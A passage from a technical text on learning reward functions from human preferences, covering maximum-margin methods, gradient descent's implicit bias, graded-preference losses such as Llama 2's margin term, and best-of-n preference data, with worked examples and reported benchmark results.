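Later methods compare the expert's action with every alternative, not just the second-best. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) adds up the differences in utility. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, requires each difference to be at least 1 but allows slack, much as a ranking SVM does.

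When there are too many policies to compare at once, the learner can add them one at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) outlines a 2004 algorithm by Abbeel and Ng that does this. The algorithm starts with a random policy and finds the reward weights that put the expert furthest ahead. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies the expert must beat, and repeats.

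Maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, varies the margin by which the demonstration must outscore each alternative path. According to the *Survey*, its constraints include a loss that measures how much an alternative's visits to states differ from the expert's. The more they differ, the larger the margin has to be.

### UTA and robust ordinal regression

Decision analysts had worked on a version of this problem since at least 1982, when Éric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published UTA (for *utilités additives*, "additive utilities"). A decision maker ranks a few familiar options, such as cars, and the method looks for a utility function that reproduces the ranking. The function adds together one curve per feature. Each curve is made of straight segments, which never slope downwards if the feature is desirable. The worst and best possible options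 score 0 and 1. Fixing this range makes the required utility differences meaningful, as limiting the length of the weight vector does. If no function fits the ranking, UTA adds error terms to the utilities and minimises their total.

Many functions can still fit the preferences, so some later variants use the one that maximises the smallest utility difference between a preferred option and the one it beat. Suppose that in the four-option example an answer can have at most two facts and two warnings. If utility is linear in both features and the best possible answer scores 1, the weights a and b must satisfy 2a + 2b = 1. The smallest difference is then largest, at ¼, when both weights are ¼. P and R score 0.5, and Q and S score 0.25.

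If each line may bend at one fact or one warning, the margin can rise to ½. P and R still score 0.5, but Q and S drop to zero, so a single fact is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.5. The labels do not support this strange valuation. It arises because Q and S each lost their only comparison, and lowering a loser's utility is the easiest way to increase the winner's lead.

Robust ordinal regression, which Salvatore Greco, Vincent Mousseau and Roman Słowiński developed in 2008, keeps every utility function that fits the labels instead of choosing one. A preference is necessary if it holds under all of these functions and possible if it holds under at least one. In the linear example, an answer with two facts and one warning necessarily beats R, which has two warnings, because the two answers differ by two facts against one warning, just as P and Q do. "S beats Q" and "Q beats S" are both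 possible, but neither is necessary.

To test whether "Q beats S" is possible, an analyst can add it to the labels and maximise the smallest utility difference. If the maximum is positive, some utility function fits the labels and ranks Q above S. Listing the possible and necessary conclusions summarises two labels more faithfully than a single weight vector does. But necessary conclusions may be rare in a flexible model. If utility can be nonlinear, for example, the two-warning answer R might beat the answer with two facts and one warning. The analysis also assumes that the labels are right. One mistaken label can rule out the true utility function, and the remaining functions will then agree on some false conclusions.

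### Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin

A team that uses the plain logistic loss, with neither a margin term nor a penalty, may still end up near the maximum-margin direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that if the data are separable and the step size is small enough, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are

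w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a difference of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. The length of the trained weight vector goes to infinity, but its direction approaches that of ŵ, wherever training started.

The reason is that once a pair's utility difference d is large, its effect on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−d). A pair with a difference of 5 then has about 148 times the effect of a pair with a difference of 10. As all the differences grow, the pairs with the smallest differences, called the support vectors, dominate the updates.

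Training starts in the direction that maximises the total utility difference and gradually turns toward the one that maximises the smallest difference. The example with "P beats Q" counted twice shows this change. At zero weights, both options in every pair have equal utility, so every label has equal influence on the first step. That step therefore follows the sum of the difference vectors, (3, 0), and puts S ahead of R. With a step size of 0.1 on the total loss, R and S stay in the wrong order for nine steps. By then the model fits "P beats Q" fairly well, so the other label has more influence, and the tenth step puts R ahead.

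Penalised solutions also converge to the maximum margin as the penalty vanishes, provided the loss meets a condition given by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*. They show that the hinge, exponential and logistic losses meet it. With the logistic loss, n pairs and weights of length B, a direction with normalised margin m has a total loss of at most about n·e^(−Bm), and a direction with a smaller normalised margin m′ has a loss of at least about e^(−Bm′). The first direction therefore has the lower loss once B(m − m′) exceeds log n, and a weaker penalty allows a larger B. By this bound, with 100,000 pairs and margins of 0.71 and 0.70, the first direction is better once B exceeds about 1,150.

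An extremely wide normal prior selects the maximum-margin direction, so it is not neutral. The table compares the solutions when "P beats Q" counts twice.

| Objective | Weights (a, b) | P's lead over Q | R's lead over S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total difference, length 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Logistic loss, normal prior with s = 1 | (0.66, 0.38) | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Logistic loss, normal prior with s = 10 | (3.75, 3.52) | 3.98 | 3.29 |
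| Maximum margin, required difference of 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) connects the two theorems. For a convex loss that decreases smoothly to zero, gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the penalised solutions do, and the two directions are the same. That direction need not maximise the margin. *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models* (2019) gives the example of a loss that falls like 1/d as the difference d grows. Multiplying all the weights by 10 divides every pair's loss by 10, so pairs with large differences keep their relative influence.

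Both theorems concern only the direction of the weights, which doesn't determine every ranking. In the table, S leads Q by a − b, which is 0.28 for s = 1 and 0.23 for s = 10. The lead approaches (log 2)/3, or about 0.23, as the prior widens, and gradient descent gives the same limit. The maximum-margin weights make S and Q tie because this lead becomes negligible compared with weights that grow without limit. Yet in a policy trained with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the same lead would multiply the odds of S over Q by 10.

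Starting values can also matter for a long time. Suppose the weight c on the list feature starts at 100 in the original two-label example. The loss on the two labels doesn't depend on c, so gradient descent leaves c at 100. T, the list with no facts and no warnings, keeps its utility of 100, while P's utility grows like 2 log t. With a step size of 0.1, P needs more than 10²² steps to overtake T.

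Training approaches the maximum-margin direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that over t training steps the loss falls like 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction falls only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the distance.

### What the theorems cover in neural networks

The result applies directly when developers train only a reward model's final linear layer and that layer can separate the data. Soudry and colleagues extend it to training any single layer, provided the loss reaches zero and the network's ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) eventually stop switching on and off. Both cases differ from ordinary training, which changes all the layers together.

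*Position* (2026) describes a partial extension to that case by Lyu and Li, who showed in 2020 that a similar result holds for homogeneous networks. In these networks, multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Lyu and Li also saw the normalised margin grow during training on small image datasets. Language models are generally not homogeneous, because their residual connections add a layer's input to its output without scaling it. Even for homogeneous networks, the margin is measured relative to the size of the parameters, and Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions.

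The choice of optimiser can also affect which direction the classifier learns. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small artificial dataset with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. After two million passes over the data, Adam had fitted every label but had not converged to the maximum-margin direction, while gradient descent did. They also cite later work on AdaGrad, a similar optimiser, whose final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

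They report one experiment with a full neural network, which learned to classify the photographs in the CIFAR10 dataset.

| Passes over the data | Size of last layer's weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights kept growing, and the validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss may just reflect larger weights, and that engineers should watch the error rate instead. But most of the drop in validation error came before the training error reached zero. Between 400 and 4,000 passes, the validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence that a growing margin helped.

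The advice also suits classifiers better than reward models, because a KL-regularised policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Developers often stop training after one or two passes over the data, so theorems about the limit of training may have little relevance to the reward models they use.

### Near-ties and wrong labels

Like IPO's target, the required difference of 1 is the same for every pair, so it exaggerates small differences. Suppose the team scores facts and warnings in tenths, and a rater prefers a response that scores 0.1 lower on facts and 0.2 higher on warnings. The feature difference is (−0.1, 0.2), a tenth of the one for R over S. Any weights that rank R above S also fit the new label, so adding it doesn't change the set of error-free weights.

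The maximum-margin solution nevertheless moves from (1, 1) to (4, 7). P now leads Q by 1, the new pair also differs by 1, and R leads S by 10. The new weights also place Q well above S, although nobody has compared them. If the true weights are (3, 2), the new pair's true difference is 0.1 and S is better than Q. Logistic loss with a normal prior of s = 1 changes the weights much less, from (0.40, 0.40) to about (0.40, 0.44), because a label on two similar options has only a weak effect.

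Dividing each difference vector by its length would remove the distortion here but also discard information about how much the options differ. Another method in Wirth and colleagues' table averages over a range of thresholds, which gives near-ties a preference probability close to one half. Margins based on human ratings can distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, but they require more than binary labels.

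The maximum-margin solution also depends on very few pairs. Adding one comparison of S and Q to the original two labels makes the maximum-margin weights exactly (3, 2) if the rater prefers S and exactly (2, 3) if the rater prefers Q. When the true weights are (3, 2), a Bradley-Terry rater mistakenly chooses Q about 27% of the time, and that one mistake changes the solution to (2, 3). A thousand more copies of "P beats Q" and "R beats S" would not change the solution, because they only repeat existing constraints.

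Slack allows the ranking SVM to ignore the wrong label. With one copy of each of the three labels, including the wrong one, it returns weights of (1, 1) for C between 1.5 and 3 and (2, 3) for C of 8 or more. Between 3 and 8, the weights move gradually from the first pair of values to the second. The team can choose C by testing on held-out pairs, but C also applies to correct labels on difficult pairs, so a low value would have led the model to ignore "S beats Q" just as readily.

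### Feature units

Like that of a zero-centred prior, the effect of a bound on the weights depends on the units of the features. If the only preference is for an option with features (1, 1) over one with features (0, 0), the shortest weight vector that gives a utility difference of 1 is (½, ½), so the two features count equally.

Recording the first feature in units ten times smaller, such as millimetres instead of centimetres, changes the preferred option to (10, 1) and makes the maximum-margin weights proportional to (10, 1). One original unit of the first feature is ten new units, so it adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the utility for every 1 that a unit of the second feature adds. The ratio in original units has gone from 1:1 to 100:1, although the options and the rater's choice are the same.

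The factor of ten applies twice. The first feature's numbers are ten times larger, so each unit of weight on it adds ten times as much to the utility difference, and the solution therefore also gives it ten times the weight. In general, measuring a feature in units k times smaller changes the ratio by a factor of k².

Measuring the weights differently changes the result but doesn't remove the problem. If the team limits the largest weight instead of the length, the ratio becomes 10:1. If it limits the sum of the absolute weights, the first feature gets all the weight. The training algorithm can also determine this choice implicitly. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent favors a large margin relative to the length of the weight vector, while coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favors one relative to the sum of the absolute weights.

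Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, and the *Survey* cites a proof that the method's accuracy depends closely on how the features are scaled. Units matter less when the labels constrain the weights tightly. In the four-option example, the maximum-margin weights stay at (1, 1) in original units even if the team records each fact as 10 points. P and R both lead by at least 1 only if a and b are both at least 1, so (1, 1) is the smallest solution however the team scales the two features.

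## Margins from graded labels, and other added measurements

A team can ask raters how strong each preference is, instead of requiring the same difference for every pair. A rater who chooses P over Q can also say whether P is much better or only slightly better.

The two labels in the four-option example lacked this information. With weights (a, b), P leads Q by 2a − b and R leads S by 2b − a, so the first lead exceeds the second by 3(a − b), which is three times S's lead over Q. If the linear form is right, a rater who finds P's advantage over Q bigger than R's advantage over S has therefore implied that S beats Q, although nobody asked about that pair.

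### Subtracting a margin

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models, describes the best-known use of graded labels. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(u(preferred) − u(rejected) − m)

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Suppose the preferred response currently leads by 1. The ordinary logistic loss has a slope of −0.27 there, and with m = 3 the slope is −0.88, so training pushes the two utilities apart about three times as hard. As *APLOT* (2025) points out, the push fades once the difference exceeds the margin.

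Unlike the push from a hinge loss, however, this push never stops completely, so separable data still have no finite optimum. The margin changes the relative size of the differences. When the utility difference d is large, the loss is close to e^m · e^(−d), as if the pair counted e^m times. With margins of 3 for P over Q and 1 for R over S, gradient descent increases both differences without limit, but the gap between them settles at 3 − 1 = 2, and S ends up ahead of Q by ⅔. If the margins equaled the true differences of 4 and 1, S's lead over Q would settle at its true value of 1.

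When labels conflict, the margin distorts the result. Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons and every label has a margin of 1 in favour of whichever option won. The total loss is

−7 log σ(d − 1) − 3 log σ(−d − 1)

With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of about 1.43, compared with 0.85 under the plain logistic loss. A difference of 1.43 implies that A wins 81% of the time, when it actually wins 70%. More labels don't correct this, since 700 wins out of 1,000 give the same difference. A margin of 3 raises the implied win rate to 96%.

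The reason is that this loss, like the hinge loss, does not correspond to a probability of choosing A or B. At d = 0, σ(d − 1) and σ(−d − 1) are both 0.27, which leaves 46% for some third outcome, such as a tie. If raters must pick a winner, the data contain no such outcome, so the fit exaggerates the difference.

### What the margin did for Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta compared two sets of margins with the plain loss on held-out helpfulness comparisons. The table gives the share of pairs that each reward model ordered correctly.

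| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small: 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain in accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points on the clearest pairs and half a point on average. Tripling the margins added almost nothing and slightly hurt accuracy on near-ties. The margin also pushed rewards towards two extremes, more so when it was large, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the reward distribution. Normalising the rewards would not undo the change, because the relative sizes of the differences between rewards have changed.

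A year later Meta dropped the margin term. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the reason that its improvements diminished as the amount of data grew. This is plausible because a model trained on binary labels already does much better on strong preferences than on weak ones, as the first row of the table shows. With enough similar pairs, the labels themselves carry information about strength, while the distortion from the margin does not shrink. The mix of data may also have mattered, because as Llama 2's responses improved, raters marked more pairs as negligibly different, and those pairs had a margin of zero.

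### Multiplying the loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried putting the grade outside the logarithm:

loss = −m log σ(u(preferred) − u(rejected))

with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A strong preference then counts as three copies of a slight one. They call this the scaled loss.

If all the labels for a pair have the same grade, the scaled loss has the same optimum as the plain loss, so a 7–3 split still gives a reward gap of 0.85. If the grades differ, the scaled loss and the margin loss can produce different winners. Suppose seven raters find A slightly better and three find B much better. With weights of 1 and 3, the scaled loss gives A 7 points and B 9, which puts B ahead by 0.25. With margins of 1 and 3, the margin loss puts A ahead by about 1.3. Under the scaled loss, a minority with strong preferences can therefore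 outweigh a majority with weak ones.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

| Loss | Trained directly | Trained after a model of absolute ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest both times, but each score has a sampling error of at least half a point. When the same three losses were applied to direct preference optimisation, the differences were smaller than the reported error. On Arena Hard, a test of chat quality, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each give or take almost 3 points.

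*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) nevertheless cites this comparison as the reason for using the scaled loss on a newer Llama model. Another reward model, INF-ORM, multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 depending on how GPT-4o graded the pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* copies that scheme for a baseline but calls it a loss "with margin", so readers can't identify the method from the name alone. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still subtracts margins, by default using evenly spaced values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiplied by a chosen coefficient. Most reward models use neither method, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which says that they have no regularisation beyond the standard loss.

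### Turning grades into target probabilities

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use the grade to set a finite target. If m is the measured gap in quality between two answers, they assume that raters would prefer the better one with probability σ(γm), where γ is a constant. They then train on that probability instead of on a label of 1:

loss = −σ(γm) log σ(d) − (1 − σ(γm)) log σ(−d)

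The best difference is d = γm. This is label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for each pair. If a judge scores two answers 9 and 7 out of 10 and γ = 1, the target is 88% and the best difference is 2.

The next table applies these losses to the four-option example, with a grade of 3 for P over Q and 1 for R over S. For the losses without a finite optimum, it gives the values that gradient descent approaches.

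| Loss | Finite optimum? | P's lead over Q minus R's lead over S | S's lead over Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | No | 0 | 0 |
| Scaled by 3 and 1 | No | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | No | 2 | 0.67 |
| Target probabilities σ(3) and σ(1) | Yes | 2 | 0.67 |
| True weights (3, 2) | | 3 | 1 |

All three ways of using the grades rank S above Q, as the true weights do. Only the target probabilities also give the utilities a scale, γ, which Kim and colleagues tune on validation data.

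They tested the method by fine-tuning Gemma language models with direct preference optimisation on two kinds of data. In the first, GPT-4 had rated each answer from 1 to 10. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MT-bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose only from 7.40 to 7.53. In the second, the quality gap came from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. There, plain direct preference optimisation lowered the score from 6.84 before preference training to 6.49, while the graded targets raised it to 7.23. Votes are a crude measure of quality, but using them to estimate which preferences were weak apparently worked better than treating every preference as certain. As a judge of other models' answers on RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 73.0 to 75.6, although its safety score fell from 73.7 to 71.1.

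*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that all of these losses are ad hoc, because none of them follows from a model of how people assign grades. It proposes ordinal regression instead. In the usual version, the rater perceives the utility difference plus some random error and reports the grade whose range contains the result. Suppose "slightly better" covers perceived differences from 0 to 2 and "much better" covers everything above 2. With logistic errors, the chance that a rater calls A slightly better is

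σ(d) − σ(d − 2)

The chance of a slight preference is highest at d = 1 and falls on both sides, so a slight preference is evidence against both a large difference and a negative one. The chance of "much better" is σ(d − 2), which is the Llama 2 formula with a margin of 2. Under this model, subtracting a margin is right for the top grade and wrong for the others. The chance of the top grade still keeps rising with d, so no finite d maximizes it. But the algorithm learns the boundaries between grades from the data, so nobody has to choose the margin for "much better" in advance.

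### How consistent the grades are

Grades replace an assumption about utility differences with the assumption that raters use the scale in the same way. Wang and colleagues had three to five people grade each pair in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and the raters agreed only moderately. Their raw agreement was 0.489 on a weighted version of Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

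The researchers raised this figure to 0.878 by cleaning the data. For each pair, they kept the three most similar grades and averaged them. They dropped pairs whose three grades were still too far apart or whose average rounded to zero, which removed about 30% of the pairs. The higher figure therefore applies only to pairs with three similar grades, after the outlying grades were removed. Filtering also discards useful evidence, because a pair that splits raters evenly suggests a utility difference near zero, and conflicting labels keep logistic estimates finite.

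For large differences, spending the same money on more binary labels would probably not be better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, five raters agree unanimously 91% of the time if the true difference is 4 and 78% of the time if it is 3, so five binary labels barely distinguish the two, while a grade might. For small differences, binary labels do better, since a 3–2 split is already informative and doesn't require raters to agree on what "slightly" means. Grades also reflect the raters' biases, so someone who likes long answers may well call a long answer "much better".

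### Ranking comparisons by strength

A team can avoid the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses these judgements to set margins. The current utility difference of the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair, and the two pairs can come from different prompts. In the version for direct preference optimisation, the margins were initially unbounded and the loss could explode, so the method limits how quickly they change.

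*ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by preference strength without asking raters how strong their preferences are. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can indicate strength, as can the level of agreement among raters. Neither is reliable across a whole dataset, because some people read faster and some texts are longer. The method therefore divides the comparisons into groups, for example one per rater, and uses only the order of the times within each group.

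It then fits the utilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The items in the ranking are whole comparisons, each with its utility difference as its score, plus a dummy item at the bottom with a score of 0. Suppose a rater chose P over Q in 1.2 seconds and R over S in 2.3 seconds. With s₁ = 2a − b and s₂ = 2b − a, the probability of this ranking is

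e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The first factor is high only if P's lead is well above both zero and R's lead. The second is the Bradley-Terry probability that R beats S. If a group contains a single comparison, only its Bradley-Terry probability remains, so a team can mix timed and untimed labels.

Fitting the ranking without error requires s₁ > s₂, and hence a > b, so S beats Q. The scale of the weights is still undetermined, because multiplying weights that fit the ranking by a large number still raises the probability towards 1. But the maximum-margin weights move closer to the true direction, (3, 2). They are proportional to (5, 4) for the enlarged set of constraints and to (1, 1) for the two labels alone.

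The paper introduces the Pearson distance correlation to measure this kind of improvement. It is the correlation, over many randomly drawn pairs of options, between the absolute difference in their true utilities and the absolute difference in their learned ones. Shifting or rescaling the utilities does not change it. In the four-option example, it is 0.66 for weights (1, 1) and 0.94 for (5, 4).

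In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* used 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same accuracy and distance correlation. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times, so it came from the information in them. They also report gains in language modelling, with rater agreement as the signal, and in simulated control tasks. The simulated times follow a known law, but a real rater who spends two minutes on a pair may be reading a long answer. Grouping comparisons by rater and text length reduces this problem, but only for the influences on response time that the team knows about.

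In principle, enough comparisons of this kind can determine utility up to scale and an added constant, as choices between gambles do. But the two methods may give different functions, because Savage's warning about riskless utility applies here too.

### Absolute labels for single answers

Raters can also judge one answer at a time. Wang and colleagues had helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale for the same prompts and answers, and trained a model to predict them by least squares. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the model trained on comparisons with the scaled loss. Its outputs usually stayed between 0 and 4, so a score of 3 meant "mostly helpful" for any prompt. The rewards from the best comparison-based model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no meaning on their own. But ratings miss fine distinctions. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently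 preferred one answer.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* combines the two kinds of label in order to learn both a mean reward r and a spread s for each answer. The spread represents disagreement among people. With normally distributed utilities, the chance that A beats B is

Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Comparisons alone cannot determine both r and s, mainly because multiplying every r and s by the same positive number leaves the preference probability unchanged (Proposition 1 in the paper). Strong disagreement about answers of very different quality therefore looks the same as slight disagreement about answers of similar quality.

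The remedy is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each answer: does its quality reach a low threshold τ₁, and does it reach a high threshold τ₂? If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of people who say yes, then

(r − τ₁) / s = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and (r − τ₂) / s = Φ⁻¹(q₂)

These two equations in two unknowns have a unique solution (Proposition 2). Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of people say that an answer passes the first and 50% say that it passes the second, then r = 2 and s = 2. If the shares are 98% and 50%, r is still 2 but s is 1. Raters would split evenly between these two answers, but they are far more likely to find the first one bad. The thresholds fix the constant and the scale. The proof doesn't use the comparisons, which serve to make the estimates more precise.

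In the experiments, the researchers answered the two questions using scores from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model instead of human judgments. They chose thresholds so that fixed shares of the answers passed. With the smaller DeepSeek judge and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to 80.4% for one training dataset and from 79.4% to 83.8% for another. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, it fell from 59.3% to 58.2% for the first dataset and rose from 60.9% to 61.4% for the second. Halving the number of anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

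The anchored models also chose better answers in best-of-n selection, as judged by a separate reward model used as a proxy for ground truth, and they remained stable during reinforcement learning. Scoring each answer by a low quantile of its reward distribution, which penalises a wide spread, helped further.

These results support adding absolute labels more than they support the theory. The anchors added scores from another, often much larger, model, and some of the gain must come from that. Also, when a judge gives each answer one fixed score, its scores for that answer don't vary, so the learned spread may partly reflect how hard the score is to predict rather than how much people differ.

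### Choosing which answers to compare

So far the added measurements have concerned answers or pairs that the team already has. The choice of pairs also affects what a model can learn, and it costs nothing extra per label. Pukdee and colleagues, whose result on misspecified Bradley-Terry models came up earlier, show that the model holds exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions p₊ and p₋. The learned reward is then

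r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y))

plus a constant. An answer that makes up 6% of the preferred answers and 2% of the rejected ones gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. They warn that the model may be wrong when someone creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, since the two are then closely related. Meta did something similar for Llama 3, where raters sometimes improved the answer they had chosen and the edited version ranked above the original.

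They then ask how many comparisons a team needs. A learned reward function orders a pair correctly if its error in the utility difference is smaller than the true difference, so large true differences make ordering easier. (They call each pair's difference its margin.) The error depends on connectivity, which they define as the smallest possible value, over all pairs of reward functions f and g in the model class, of

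(average squared gap between f's and g's utility differences on the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test answers)

Low connectivity means two reward functions can nearly agree on all the training data and still disagree about the test answers. In the four-option example with two features, connectivity is 3.6 if the test answers are the same four options. With the list feature, it is 0, because two functions that differ only in the weight on lists agree perfectly on both training pairs.

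For any threshold k, their Theorem 6.8 guarantees an accuracy of at least

(share of test pairs with a true difference of at least k) − C / (k² · connectivity)

where C shrinks as the number of labels grows. They checked how well these quantities explain results on real data by training linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers.

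| Training data | Learned utility difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller utility differences, as its higher connectivity would suggest. But the dataset with the lowest connectivity did slightly better than HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. Four datasets are too few to show how much each quantity matters. The table also uses learned utility differences, while the theorem is about true utility differences, which nobody can observe.

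### Best-of-n preference data

Many teams build their pairs by generating n answers to a prompt, taking the best as the preferred answer, and using a random other answer or the worst one as the rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward function such data produce. The mathematics is simplest if the rejected answer is a separate random draw. Let F(y) be the share of generated answers that are no better than y. If each individual answer is rare, the learned difference between A and B is close to

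(n − 1) · log(F(A) / F(B))

The ranking is correct, but the size of the difference depends on the answers' percentiles and on n, not on how much better A is. If A beats 90% of the generated answers and B beats 50%, the difference is 0.59 for n = 2 and 8.8 for n = 16. If A is acceptable and B is dangerous, but A is at the 51st percentile and B at the 50th, the difference for n = 2 is just 0.02, and a KL-regularised policy trained on this reward would hardly distinguish them.

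When the rejected answer comes from the same n candidates, as it usually does, the preferred answer is always the better one. The labels then never conflict, so a flexible model has no finite optimum even with unlimited data. If the model class bounds the rewards, the solution approaches the solution for separate draws as n grows.

A larger n increases the learned differences, which makes the ranking easier to learn, but it lowers connectivity because nearly every comparison involves one of the few best answers. In simulations, large values of n worked best with few training pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. With answers from a Llama model to UltraFeedback prompts, n = 16 also helped most when pairs were scarce. As the number of pairs grew, small values of n matched it but never did better.

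On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring generated answers improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it. This is probably because mediocre answers fall between harmful and acceptable ones, which increases the learned difference between the two.

The paper recommends a large n when labels are scarce. In the Llama experiment, where a reward model did the labelling, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2. The paper says that a person could find the best of n answers with about log₂ n comparisons in a knockout tournament, but that is the number of rounds. The tournament takes n − 1 comparisons, or 15 for n = 16, so 2,048 pairs would need 30,720 human judgements, compared with 8,192 for n = 2. A large n reduces the work only if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which is more realistic for pictures than for medical advice.
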